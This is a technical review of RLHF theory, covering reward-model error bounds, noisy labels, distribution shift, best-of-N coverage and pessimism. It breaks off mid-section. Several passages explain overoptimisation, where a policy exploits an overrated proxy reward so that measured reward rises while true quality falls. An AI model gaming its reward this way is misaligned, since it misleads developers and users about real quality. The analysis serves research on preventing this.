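# Generalisation of reward-model-based alignment: bounds on true preference performance and the evidence on scaling

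## Measured performance, true performance and the gap between them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use those comparisons to train a second model that scores answers. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The method suits tasks where nobody can write a rule for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, name ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMA2 among the systems built this way.

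The reward model's score estimates how people would judge an answer, based on a finite number of comparisons. Training raises the score on a finite set of prompts and usually stops short of the maximum. The trained model also writes answers unlike those the labellers saw. The score therefore tends to overstate the quality of the answers, and researchers have developed a body of theory to try to bound by how much.

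### From comparisons to a trained policy

A language model is a policy, π(y|x), that gives a probability to every possible answer y to a prompt x. The usual pipeline, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), starts from a pretrained model that developers have fine-tuned on good example answers. This model, the reference policy π₀, writes two answers to each of many prompts, and labellers mark the one they prefer, which yields M comparisons. In practice the answers may also come from older versions of the model or from people, and the choice affects what the model learns. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the model may learn refusals and formatting from the data but little about subtle truthfulness.

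To turn choices into scores, most of this literature relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a true reward r(x, y), which nobody observes, and that a labeller prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

Pr(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Two answers with equal rewards split the labellers evenly. A lead of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%.

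Developers then fit a reward model s(x, y), typically the reference policy with an extra layer that outputs a single number. They fit it by logistic regression on score differences, choosing the parameters that minimise the average of −log σ(s(x, preferred answer) − s(x, rejected answer)) over the M comparisons. The score s(x, y) is also called the proxy reward because it stands in for r.

In the last stage, a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to maximise

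average over prompts of { average of s(x, y) over the policy's answers − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) }.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The divergence is the average, over the answers the new policy gives, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new probability and its old one. If only two answers exist, and the reference policy gives each half the time while the trained policy gives the first 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If the reference policy gave the first answer only 1% of the time and the trained policy always gave it, the divergence would be ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, so making a rare answer common incurs a large penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues,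 the penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(s(x, y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. When β is small, a slight difference in score can therefore change the policy's behaviour substantially. In the two-answer example, moving from even odds to nine to one requires a score lead of β ln 9, which is only 0.22 when β is 0.1.

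Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the same solution to express the reward in terms of its optimal policy. The reward equals β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. They could therefore substitute the first term into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the policy to the comparisons with an ordinary classification loss. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning, though the policy still defines an implicit reward.

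### Two gaps

The policy's true objective, J(π), is its average true reward r over all the prompts it may receive, minus the KL penalty. The measured objective, Ĵ(π), replaces r with the reward model's score s and averages over only the n training prompts. The term "gap" is used for two different quantities.

The generalisation gap, Ĵ(π) − J(π), is the amount by which a policy's measured performance exceeds its true performance. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound its absolute size. The suboptimality gap, J(μ) − J(π), is the amount by which the true performance of π falls short of that of a comparison policy μ. Usually μ is the optimal policy, but if it is the reference policy, the gap shows whether training improved true performance.

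The generalisation gap and suboptimality do not determine each other. If a reward model overrates every answer by exactly 0.3, the generalisation gap is 0.3, but the ranking of policies is still correct and training against the reward model can reach the true optimum. If a developer has an excellent reward model and many prompts but never starts training, the measured objective of the reference policy is accurate, but the policy's suboptimality may be large. Users need the generalisation gap to judge whether to believe a reported score, while developers need the suboptimality to decide whether to collect more comparisons or train further.

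### Five sources of error

The suboptimality gap compares two policies on the true objective, but training uses only the measured one. To connect the two objectives, let P(π) be the proxy objective, which is the reward model's score minus the penalty, averaged over all prompts instead of the n sampled ones. Adding and subtracting P and Ĵ for both policies splits J(μ) − J(π) into five differences without changing its value. The last column of the table shows an invented example in which the true objective is 0.70 for the comparison policy and 0.60 for the trained policy.

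| Term | Difference | What it measures | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | J(μ) − P(μ) | Reward error on the comparison policy | 0.70 − 0.68 = 0.02 |
| 2 | P(μ) − Ĵ(μ) | Finite-prompt error on the comparison policy | 0.68 − 0.69 = −0.01 |
| 3 | Ĵ(μ) − Ĵ(π) | At most the optimisation error | 0.69 − 0.80 = −0.11 |
| 4 | Ĵ(π) − P(π) | Finite-prompt error on the trained policy | 0.80 − 0.77 = 0.03 |
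| 5 | P(π) − J(π) | Reward error on the trained policy | 0.77 − 0.60 = 0.17 |

The five terms add up to 0.10, the true shortfall. Terms 4 and 5 add up to the generalisation gap, which is 0.20 here. A developer would measure performance of 0.80 in the training run when true performance is 0.60.

Term 3, Ĵ(μ) − Ĵ(π), is at most the optimisation error, which is the difference between the highest measured objective that any available policy could reach and the one that training reached. This holds because the comparison policy cannot exceed that maximum, but the term can be far smaller than the optimisation error. If the maximum in the invented case were 0.82, the optimisation error would be 0.02, and using 0.02 in place of −0.11 would raise the total from 0.10 to 0.23. Published bounds are looser still because they replace signed errors with their absolute values, so they can be correct and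 still overstate the loss several times over.

The KL penalty cancels in the two reward-error terms because J and P apply the same penalty to a policy. This leaves the average of r − s over the comparison policy's answers and the average of s − r over the trained policy's answers. True performance suffers when the reward model underrates good answers that the trained policy fails to give, or overrates the answers it does give. Overrating is more dangerous because training favours high-scoring answers, including some that score high only by mistake. If training goes far enough, this leads to overoptimisation, where the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

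Finite-prompt error also affects the two policies differently. The comparison policy does not depend on which prompts the developer drew, so its measured objective is an average of n independent quantities, and standard inequalities limit how far such an average is likely to be from its expected value. The trained policy, however, was chosen for doing well on those same prompts, so they are not a fair sample for judging it. Suppose that 1,000 policies are equally good and that each is measured with an independent error of about 0.02. The measurement of a policy picked in advance will probably be within about 0.02 of its true value, but the highest of the 1,000 measurements will be about 0.065 too high.

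Two groups handle this dependence differently. Tang and colleagues first prove a bound for a policy fixed in advance, then a second that holds for every way of choosing the policy from the data. The second bound has an additional term that grows as the choice departs from a distribution set beforehand. For picking one of several fixed checkpoints, this term is the logarithm of their number. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, use algorithmic stability instead. They show that if swapping a single prompt barely changes the trained policy, the policy cannot have overfitted badly.

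None of these published results fully covers all five terms. Li and colleagues bound the suboptimality gap and split it into concentration, optimisation and generalisation errors, which match terms 2, 3 and 4. They assume that the true reward is available during training, so the reward-error terms vanish. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats the distribution of prompts as known and the maximisation as exact, which leaves only reward error. It bounds the suboptimality of a policy chosen by pessimism, that is, by a lower confidence bound on its reward. The guarantee holds against any comparison policy but leaves out the KL penalty. Xiong and colleagues include the penalty and split the gap against a comparison policy in much the same way as above, without the finite-prompt terms.

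Later work has mostly tightened the reward-error part. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) bounds the penalised suboptimality gap by a squared reward error, which is much smaller than the error itself once the reward model is good. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) records a matching improvement, from a guaranteed gap that shrinks as 1/√M to one that shrinks as 1/M, for data that cover the answers of a single target policy. Tang and colleagues' bound is on the other gap and corresponds to terms 4 and 5. It also accounts for two features of real training runs that the table ignores. Developers estimate each prompt's average from k sampled answers (rollouts), and they often clip extreme log-ratios when computing the KL penalty.

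For DPO the sum is simpler. With the implicit reward β log(π/π₀) as the score, the trained policy's proxy objective is exactly zero, and that of any other policy μ is −β · KL(μ ‖ π), averaged over prompts. Terms 2, 3 and 4 add up to P(μ) − P(π), which therefore cannot be positive. All of the possible loss comes from the reward-error terms, which remain even though DPO trains no separate reward model. If a DPO run stops early, the loss comes from the poor implicit reward it leaves.

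### The constant that comparisons leave open

Comparisons carry no information about the absolute level of a reward. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt does not change the differences between those rewards, so the Bradley–Terry probabilities stay the same. Zhao proves this for any shift that depends only on the prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues add that two rewards that differ by such a shift lead to the same optimal policy.

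The separate terms of the decomposition do depend on it. If the reward model's scores sit 5 points too high on some prompt, the reward error on the comparison policy falls by 5 there and the reward error on the trained policy rises by 5. Either figure, taken alone, is arbitrary. Taken together they equal

average over prompts of { average of (r − s) over μ's answers − average of (r − s) over π's answers },

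and the constant cancels. It cancels between the two finite-prompt terms as well, and within term 3.

Proofs that ignore this can produce needlessly bad bounds. Zhu and colleagues, who model an answer's reward as a weighted sum of its features, give an example with two answers whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing these answers gives information only about the weight on the second feature, because the first feature is the same in both. A bound on the first answer's absolute reward can therefore fail completely. Subtracting the second answer's features from both solves the problem, because the factor that causes the failure is then at most 1. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) avoids the same problem by measuring every reward relative to the policy that generated the data.

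The generalisation gap has no such cancellation because it involves only one policy, so its value is defined only once the true and proxy rewards are on a common scale. Tang and colleagues assume that both rewards lie between 0 and 1, and their bound depends on the mean squared difference between them on the reward model's training data. They acknowledge that pairwise labels do not normally reveal this quantity. Anyone applying the bound to a real system must therefore obtain it from another source, so the suboptimality gap is better supported when comparisons are the only evidence.

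### Labels that miss what people want

All five terms measure distance from the true reward r, which is defined as the score that the labellers' choices reflect. If labellers have no time to check facts and prefer a fluent false answer to a clumsy true one, the false answer has the higher true reward. Every term could then be zero while the policy misleads its users. Zhao warns against equating a scalar reward with human values and lists fatigue, task instructions, differences in expertise and disagreement about values among the influences on a label.

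Disagreement is a particular problem because the Bradley–Terry model treats it as noise. Suppose that 60% of labellers firmly want a short answer and 40% firmly want a long one. The fitted reward for the short answer is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41, just as it would be if every labeller slightly preferred it. If the reference policy gives each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the short answer 98% of the time, so the 40% who wanted a long answer almost never get one. Sometimes no true reward exists. If one labeller ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts even odds for every pair.

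More data from the same labellers would only estimate the same r more precisely. Testing on held-out comparisons does not reliably expose the fault either. Zhao observes that high accuracy on them can coexist with systematic failure on a subgroup of prompts or for a minority of raters. Li and colleagues draw a related warning from their theorem, which is that the stability that makes a trained policy generalise also preserves biases from the training data in the deployed model.

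## Reward-model error from a finite set of comparisons

Even if every label follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, M comparisons determine the reward only approximately. Zhu and colleagues bound the error for a linear reward, r(x, y) = θ*·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of d features describing the prompt x and answer y, and θ* is the unknown list of weights. The features are usually the inputs to the language model's last layer. Training fits the weights and keeps the features fixed.

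Developers usually train the whole network, but theorists often study the linear case because it reduces the problem to logistic regression. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) shows that, in this case, bounding the policy's suboptimality depends mainly on bounding the error in the estimated weights. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) still builds on the same estimator.

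Estimating rewards from a finite set of comparisons works only if answers share features. The Bradley–Terry model is also used to rate chess players, but in chess there are far more games than players. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that in RLHF the number of answers is comparable to the number of comparisons. If each answer's score were a separate parameter, most scores would depend on one or two comparisons, and nothing would link them to the other scores.

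### The linear bound, step by step

Let z be the difference between the features of the two answers in a comparison, so that θ·z is the predicted difference in reward. The fitted weights θ̂ minimise the average logistic loss over the M comparisons. The error in the weights is Δ = θ̂ − θ*, and the proof compares the loss at θ̂ with the loss at θ*.

It begins with the curvature of the loss, which shows how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from the truth. For a predicted difference t, the second derivative of the logistic loss is

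σ(t)(1 − σ(t)) = 1/(2 + exp(t) + exp(−t)).

This equals 1/4 at t = 0 and shrinks towards zero as t grows in either direction. If no two answers can differ in reward by more than R, and the fit considers only weights that respect this limit, the second derivative is never below γ = 1/(2 + exp(R) + exp(−R)). Moving the weights by Δ therefore adds at least (γ/2)u² to the loss, on top of its linear change, where

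u² = average over the M comparisons of (Δ·z)².

The quantity u is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward differences on the training pairs. Zhu and colleagues write it as a norm of Δ defined by the data covariance, the average of the matrices zzᵀ. If both answers in each pair are drawn independently from one policy, and the reward model's scores on each prompt are shifted by a constant so that their errors average zero, u is about √2 times e, the root-mean-square reward error.

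The next step bounds the gradient of the loss at the true weights, which would be zero with infinite data. With M comparisons, the gradient is an average of M independent terms. Each term is z times the gap between the true probability and the label, and has mean zero. A yes-or-no label has variance at most 1/4, so each of the d directions contributes at most 1/(4M) to the expected squared size of the gradient, measured relative to the data covariance. The gradient's typical size G is therefore at most ½√(d/M).

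Because θ̂ minimises the loss, its loss cannot exceed that of θ*. The rise due to curvature must then be no larger than the fall due to the gradient:

(γ/2)u² ≤ G·u, so u ≤ 2G/γ, which is typically at most (1/γ)√(d/M).

The published bound holds with probability 1 − δ, has d + log(1/δ) in place of d, and includes an unspecified constant factor. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on the √(d/M) rate for the resulting policy.

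In the bound, M is the number of rankings, not the number of pairs. Labellers often rank several answers at once, and developers split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, but these are not independent, so the ranking adds only one to M.

### Directions the comparisons do not test

A small u guarantees accuracy only in the directions in which the compared answers differ. If labellers only compare answers of equal length, for example, the weight on length does not affect u and can take any value.

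If only a few pairs differ in some feature, a small error on the training data only weakly limits the error in the reward model's weight on that feature. Suppose 1% of pairs differ in length by one unit and the rest do not differ in length at all. A weight on length that is too high by 1 then adds only 0.01 to u², so a reward model with u = 0.1 could contain that error. A policy that learned to write answers five units longer would receive five points more reward than it should, although the reward model's error on its training data was 0.1.

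When some direction has no variation, Zhu and colleagues add a small amount λ to the covariance in every direction. This adds a term proportional to λ under the square root in the bound, which still shrinks at the same rate if λ shrinks as 1/M. However, the bound only weakly limits the error in the untested direction. More comparisons of the same kind do not help, since they still do not constrain the weight on length.

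### The cost of a wide reward range

The factor 1/γ grows roughly as exp(R). The table shows its effect for d = 4,096, the feature dimension that *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) gives for Llama models. The last two columns show how many comparisons bring u down to 0.5, first by the bound above and then by large-sample maximum-likelihood theory.

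| Largest difference R | Better answer wins | 1/γ | M by the bound | M by large-sample theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 420,000 | 83,000 |
| 3 | 95% | 22 | 8 million | 360,000 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 370 million | 2.5 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 8 trillion | 360 million |

R bounds the difference between two rewards, not the size of a single reward. Rewards between −5 and 5 can differ by 10, so they belong in the last row. Zhu and colleagues' lemma, as printed, uses the smaller range, but their proof requires the larger one.

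Some of this increase in error with R is real. A response with a reward lead of 5 wins 99.3% of comparisons and one with a lead of 6 wins 99.8%, so telling the two leads apart means counting rare upsets, whereas a lead of 1 is easy to tell from a tie. The rest comes from the proof, which combines the largest possible label noise with the smallest possible curvature. These cannot occur together, because curvature is smallest for lopsided comparisons, whose labels are predictable. The asymptotic variance that Zhu and colleagues derive takes this into account and gives u of at most about √(d/(γM)), so R = 5 multiplies the error by 12 instead of 150. This is still a worst case, because it assumes that every pair is as lopsided as R allows.

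*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) removes the exponential factor by changing which answers labellers compare. Its algorithm, SE-POPO, collects new comparisons in rounds while the policy trains. In each round, labellers compare the policy's answers with those of a fixed opponent, and the resulting policy becomes the opponent for the next round. As long as the opponent is much worse than the best policy, each round produces a policy that beats the opponent's reward by at least a constant amount. After about R rounds, the opponent is good enough that few comparisons are lopsided. As a result, the number of comparisons needed grows as R⁷.

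This guarantee requires that the candidate rewards include the true one and that the optimal policy lie within a bounded KL divergence of the reference policy. The main theorem also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features, though an appendix relaxes this. The theorem bounds the policy's suboptimality, not the reward model's error, and does not apply to a dataset collected in advance. It improves on the linear bound only when R is large. At R = 5, R⁷ is about 78,000, while the linear bound multiplies M by 1/γ², or about 23,000. As R increases from 5, R⁷ becomes the smaller factor only above R = 6.6, ignoring constants.

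The experiments support the mechanism more clearly than the size of the gain. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with a reward model in place of human labellers. After three rounds, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts, compared with 72.4% for ordinary iterative DPO. In a separate test, they varied only the source of the second answer in each pair. After two rounds, policies trained against their own answers and policies trained against the reference policy's answers both beat the reference policy about 87% of the time. The win rate against this weak opponent barely reflected the difference in their average rewards, which were −3.35 and −4.09 respectively.

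### Larger classes and the floor from misspecification

For nonlinear reward functions, the usual bounds replace d with a measure of the size of the function class. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) bounds the sum of squared errors in reward differences over all comparisons by a constant times the logarithm of the class size, apart from a term logarithmic in M. The mean squared error therefore falls as log(class size)/M.

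This bound is reasonable for a small class of functions but vacuous for a whole network. Seven billion parameters of 16 bits each allow 2 to the power of 112 billion settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 78 billion. The bound would therefore require more than 78 billion comparisons, although reward models evidently learn from far fewer. It counts every function in the class, even though training starts from a pretrained network and reaches only a small part of the class.

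The policy's loss can fall quickly even when the reward error falls slowly. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that, for a fixed class and under certain conditions, the expected loss from choosing the top-scored answer falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

All these results assume that the class contains the true reward. Zhu and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the logistic loss for each pair equals the entropy of the label, which no model can reduce, plus the KL divergence from the true preference probability to the model's. This divergence can reach zero if the class contains the true reward, but otherwise more comparisons cannot lower it below the smallest value achievable within the class.

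For example, suppose people like medium-length answers, so that short, medium and long answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 0, but the reward model can only calculate reward as length times a weight. If labellers see all three pairings equally often, the best weight is zero, which gives all three answers the same reward. The model's root-mean-square error in reward differences is then 0.82, and its loss stays 0.074 nats per comparison above the entropy, however large M is.

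The floor also depends on which pairs labellers see. If they only compared short answers with medium ones, a weight of 1 would fit perfectly and the floor would vanish, but the model would give long answers a reward of 2 when the true value is 0. A loss curve may level off either because it has reached the entropy of the labels or because the model class cannot fit them any better. Repeated labels on the same pairs would help to distinguish these two causes.

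### A bound meant to be computed

Zhu and colleagues extended their bound to smooth nonlinear rewards, but the extension contains a term that does not vanish as M grows, even when the class contains the true reward function. They left removing this term as an open problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed it in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and replaced the unknown true weights in the bound with the fitted ones. They claim that developers can compute their bound without restricting the complexity of the class.

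Chen and colleagues' proof assumes that the true reward is in the model class and that the reward, its gradient and its second derivatives vary at bounded rates with the parameters. It also requires the comparisons to test every direction in parameter space, so that the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of the reward-difference gradients is positive. They acknowledge that the bound gives no guarantee otherwise. With fewer comparisons than trainable parameters, this eigenvalue is always zero, so the bound does not cover any large reward model trained in full.

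Complexity also enters the bound through the number of parameters, d. In the nonlinear case, the theorem holds only if the parameters lie within a certain radius. The sum of the squared gradients is bounded, so the smallest eigenvalue is at most of order 1/d. Substituting this into the radius condition shows that, for fixed smoothness constants, the permitted radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d².

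In the linear case, the theorem has explicit constants. With d = 4,096, M = 100,000, δ = 0.05 and R = 5, it guarantees that u is at most 31. No error can exceed 10 in that setting, and a model that gave every answer the same score would have an error of at most 5. Changing R does not make the bound useful, because at these values of d and M it never falls below 0.93R. The paper describes this bound as tighter than the one from Zhu and colleagues, which keeps a λ term, but that term also vanishes if λ shrinks with M.

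The version based on fitted weights is much weaker because it grows in proportion to d instead of √d. At the same sizes it is at least 250, even with the most favourable curvature. Chen and colleagues tested their method on a simulated running robot, using an 84-parameter reward model and a pool of 10,000 comparisons. Even if they had used the whole pool, the bound would have been at least 13.

The theory was more useful for choosing data. A model trained on 100 comparisons ranked 73% of the pool correctly. Adding 50 randomly chosen samples raised this to 77%, while adding 50 that most increased the smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96%. The test covers a single small task, but it supports the idea behind the linear bound that comparisons help most in directions that earlier ones left untested.

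### Noisy labels

Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers sometimes prefer the worse answer, at a rate that depends only on the difference in reward. Im and Li study two other kinds of noise. In the first, each label flips with a fixed probability q, as when a labeller clicks the wrong button. In the second, the labeller prefers answer 1 with probability σ((r₁ − r₂)/ω), where a larger ω means more uncertainty.

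Uncertainty divides every difference in the fitted reward by ω, which preserves their proportions, whereas flips distort the proportions. If a quarter of labels are flipped (q = 0.25), an answer that should win 95% of comparisons wins 73%, so a reward difference of 3 is fitted as 0.98, while a difference of 1 is fitted as 0.47. No fitted difference can exceed ln 3, or about 1.1. More data would bring the fit closer to these wrong values, so flips create a misspecification floor unless the loss corrects for them. A q of 0.25 is realistic, since Im and Li cite work that found more than 25% noise in HH-RLHF, a popular preference dataset.

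Im and Li ask how often the trained model misranks a new pair, which is a less demanding question. Their theory covers DPO and related losses for a limited number of gradient steps, during which the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value. Most generalisation theory is about models trained to convergence, but developers usually stop fine-tuning before that point.

In their model, the choice is between two single-token responses, and prompts fall into two groups that prefer opposite responses. The features of each group cluster around a direction on a sphere. Let κ measure how tightly they cluster. If the two directions are far enough apart, the share of misranked pairs is at most a constant times exp(−dκ²/(5(2 + κ))), with high probability, provided that

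q ≤ ½ − (a constant) × ((2 + κ)/κ) × √(log M / M).

If each label is flipped with probability q, the average gradient towards the correct ranking is multiplied by 1 − 2q. The noise in the gradient shrinks as 1/√M, where M is the number of comparisons. The model learns the right boundary when the average gradient exceeds the noise, so the required M grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2q)². Compared with labels that are never flipped, this means about four times as many comparisons at q = 0.25 and 25 times as many at q = 0.4. At q = ½ the labels carry no information and half the rankings are wrong.

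In simulations with 512-dimensional features, Im and Li varied κ from 1/8 to 2 and averaged 100 runs per setting. As q approached 1/2, accuracy fell towards 50%, slowly at first and then roughly linearly. The decline came later with tighter clusters and larger datasets. The bound is informative over only part of the range of κ. Ignoring its unspecified constant, the bound allows 47% of pairs to be misranked at κ = 1/8, but fewer than one in 10,000 at κ = 1/2.

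They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two of Anthropic's evaluation datasets, raising the share of flipped labels in steps of five percentage points. One dataset concerned willingness to make acausal trades, and the other a desire to remove safety precautions. The distance between the average features of the two groups was 18.3 in the first dataset and 5.1 in the second. Accuracy held up under more noise on the first dataset with all three losses tested. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the groups further and was more robust, while a smaller model separated them less and was less robust. The pattern matches the theory even though the fine-tuning changed all the parameters, but the task is closer to classifying statements than to judging long answers.

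A reward model can also rank responses correctly and still have a large reward error. In the example with q = 0.25, it would rank both pairs correctly while understating one lead by a factor of three and the other by a factor of two. A policy trained with a KL penalty depends on the size of these leads as well as on which response ranks higher.

The theorem also assumes that flips are independent of the content. Im and Li expect the theorem to hold with the average flip rate when rates differ between samples. That is plausible if the differences are unrelated to the prompts. But an average of 20% could also come from labellers who are always right on four-fifths of the prompts and always wrong on the other fifth, and a flexible reward model would then learn the wrong preference on that fifth.

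## How distribution shift multiplies reward-model error

The bounds limit a reward model's average error on answers like those in its training data. Training the policy can make rare answers common, so errors that barely affected that average can then affect many of the policy's answers. The coverage coefficient C measures how far the policy has shifted toward answers that were rare in the data.

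### The change-of-measure bound

Tang and colleagues bound the difference between a policy's proxy objective and its true objective. The KL penalty is the same in both, so it cancels, and the difference is the average reward error, s − r, over the policy's answers.

The proof then moves this average onto the training data. Let w(x, y) be the probability of a prompt and answer under the policy, divided by their probability in the reward model's training data. Then

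average of (s − r) over the policy's answers = average of w · (s − r) over the training data.

An answer that the policy gives 50 times as often as the data therefore counts 50 times. Finally, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of two root mean squares:

|average of w · (s − r)| ≤ √(average of w²) · √(average of (s − r)²) = C · e.

Because w averages 1 over the training data, the average of w² is 1 plus the variance of w. That variance is the chi-squared divergence, χ², of the policy's distribution from the data's, so C = √(1 + χ²). A policy that matches the data exactly has C = 1.

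Suppose the training data contain a common answer 99% of the time and a rare one 1% of the time. The reward model scores the common answer correctly and overrates the rare one by 1, so e is 0.1. If the policy learns to give the rare answer half the time, C is 5.02 and the bound is 0.502. The true average error is 0.5, so the bound is almost exact. Now suppose the reward model instead overrates the common answer by 0.1 and scores the rare one correctly. Neither e nor C changes noticeably, so the bound is still about 0.5, but the policy's average error is only 0.05.

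The two cases differ in the correlation between w and the reward error. The policy's average error equals the average error on the training data plus the product of this correlation, √(C² − 1) and the standard deviation of the error. If the correlation is 0.1, the shift adds a tenth of what it would add in the worst case, where the correlation is 1. Training tends to raise the correlation because it makes overrated answers more common, but the correlation need not reach 1.

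The bound needs few assumptions. Every prompt and answer that the policy can produce must have some chance of appearing in the training data, and both C and e must be finite. The reward model can have any form, and the proof does not use the Bradley–Terry model. However, the bound takes e, the reward model's distance from the true reward, as given, and pairwise labels do not determine this distance.

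If the reference policy wrote the training answers, developers can in principle estimate C, because they know both policies' probabilities and C² is also the average of w over the policy's own answers. In practice, a few answers with very large ratios can dominate this average, and a modest sample may contain none of them.

### Shifts in prompts and shifts in answers

The prompts may change as well as the answers. Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of a prompt factor and a policy factor. The prompt factor is the root mean square, over the labelled prompts, of the ratio of a prompt's probability in deployment to its probability in the labelled data. The policy factor is the corresponding quantity for answers to a single prompt, at the prompt where it is largest.

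For example, if coding questions make up 5% of the labelled prompts but 50% of the prompts in deployment, the prompt factor is 2.3, so the reward-error bound more than doubles even if the policy never changes. If users ask a kind of question that the labelled data exclude, the factor is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

The split helps with diagnosis because the two factors have different remedies. Labelling a more representative set of prompts lowers the prompt factor, and collecting comparisons of answers closer to the policy's own lowers the policy factor. But the product of the two can be much larger than the overall C. Suppose the policy has a coefficient of 100 on one prompt in a thousand and 2 on all the others, and the prompts themselves have not shifted. The overall C is then 3.7, but the policy factor, and therefore the product, is 100.

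### Coverage under best-of-N

C can be calculated exactly for best-of-N sampling. The values below come from direct arithmetic, not from a published theorem. They assume that scores are continuous, so ties never occur, that the prompt distribution has not shifted, and that the reward model's training answers came from the reference policy.

Give each answer a rank q, the share of reference answers that score below it. For a single answer from the reference policy, q is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest-ranked of N answers has probability density N · q^(N−1), which is therefore also the ratio w. The average of w² is N²/(2N − 1), so

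C = N / √(2N − 1).

For large N this is about √(N/2). The same density gives a KL divergence of D = ln N − (N − 1)/N from the reference policy.

| Policy | D, in nats | C | Smallest C possible at that D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 0.64 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Best of 16 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Best of 100 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Best of 1,000 | 5.9 | 22 | 19 |
| One very rare answer, 1% of the time | 0.22 | 10,000 | 1.1 |

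The last column follows from the definitions of D and C², which are the averages of ln w and w over the policy's answers. The logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms, so C is at least exp(D/2). Best-of-N stays within 17% of this minimum, so its C is unusually small for a given KL distance.

The KL divergence sets a minimum for C but no maximum. The policy in the last row copies the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise gives one particular answer, to which the reference policy assigns a probability of one in a trillion. Its KL divergence is small, but its C is 10,000. If the log-ratios of a trained policy's answers follow a normal distribution, C equals exp(D), so a policy at 10 nats would have a C of 22,000, against a minimum of 148.

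Rewards in Tang and colleagues' analysis lie between 0 and 1, so their bound stops being informative when C · e reaches 1. If e is 0.1, this happens at C = 10, which corresponds to about 200 candidates in best-of-N.

### Why the highest estimate can be a bad choice

The suboptimality gap depends on the reward errors of two policies, so by the same argument it is at most (C(μ) + C(π)) · e when training maximises the estimated reward exactly. Here, and until the discussion of fresh comparisons, J is the average true reward without the KL penalty. The comparison policy μ is fixed, and developers may have good reason to think the data cover it. The trained policy π is whatever the maximisation produced, and C(π) may be very large.

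Zhu and colleagues prove that distribution shift can make a policy perform badly even when the reward model fits well. They study the greedy policy, which always gives the answer with the highest fitted reward. For some problems, its expected suboptimality is at least 0.1 for every M above 1, even though the reward model's error on the same data shrinks as √(d/M).

A small example shows how a reward model can have a low average error and still lead to a poor policy. Suppose that all but one of M comparisons pair a good answer, A, with a clearly worse one. The remaining comparison pairs A with a third answer, B, whose true reward is 1 below A's. B wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the best fit to the data puts B's reward as far above A's as the model class permits, say by 3. The estimated difference between A and B is then wrong by 4, but with 10,000 comparisons this one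 pair contributes a root-mean-square error of only 0.04. The greedy policy then always chooses B and loses 1 in true reward. Averaged over both outcomes of the comparison, it loses 0.27, however large M is.

The bound C · e accounts for this exactly. One in 2M answers in the data is B, so a policy that always gives B has C = √(2M). As M grows, e falls at the same rate as C rises, so their product stays at 4, the amount by which the reward model overrates B. A larger dataset helps only if it includes more comparisons involving B.

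### How pessimism removes the trained policy's coverage

Pessimism changes the rule for choosing a policy. Suppose that, for every policy π, the estimated average reward is within a known margin b(π) of the true average. A pessimistic method picks the policy for which the estimate minus the margin is highest.

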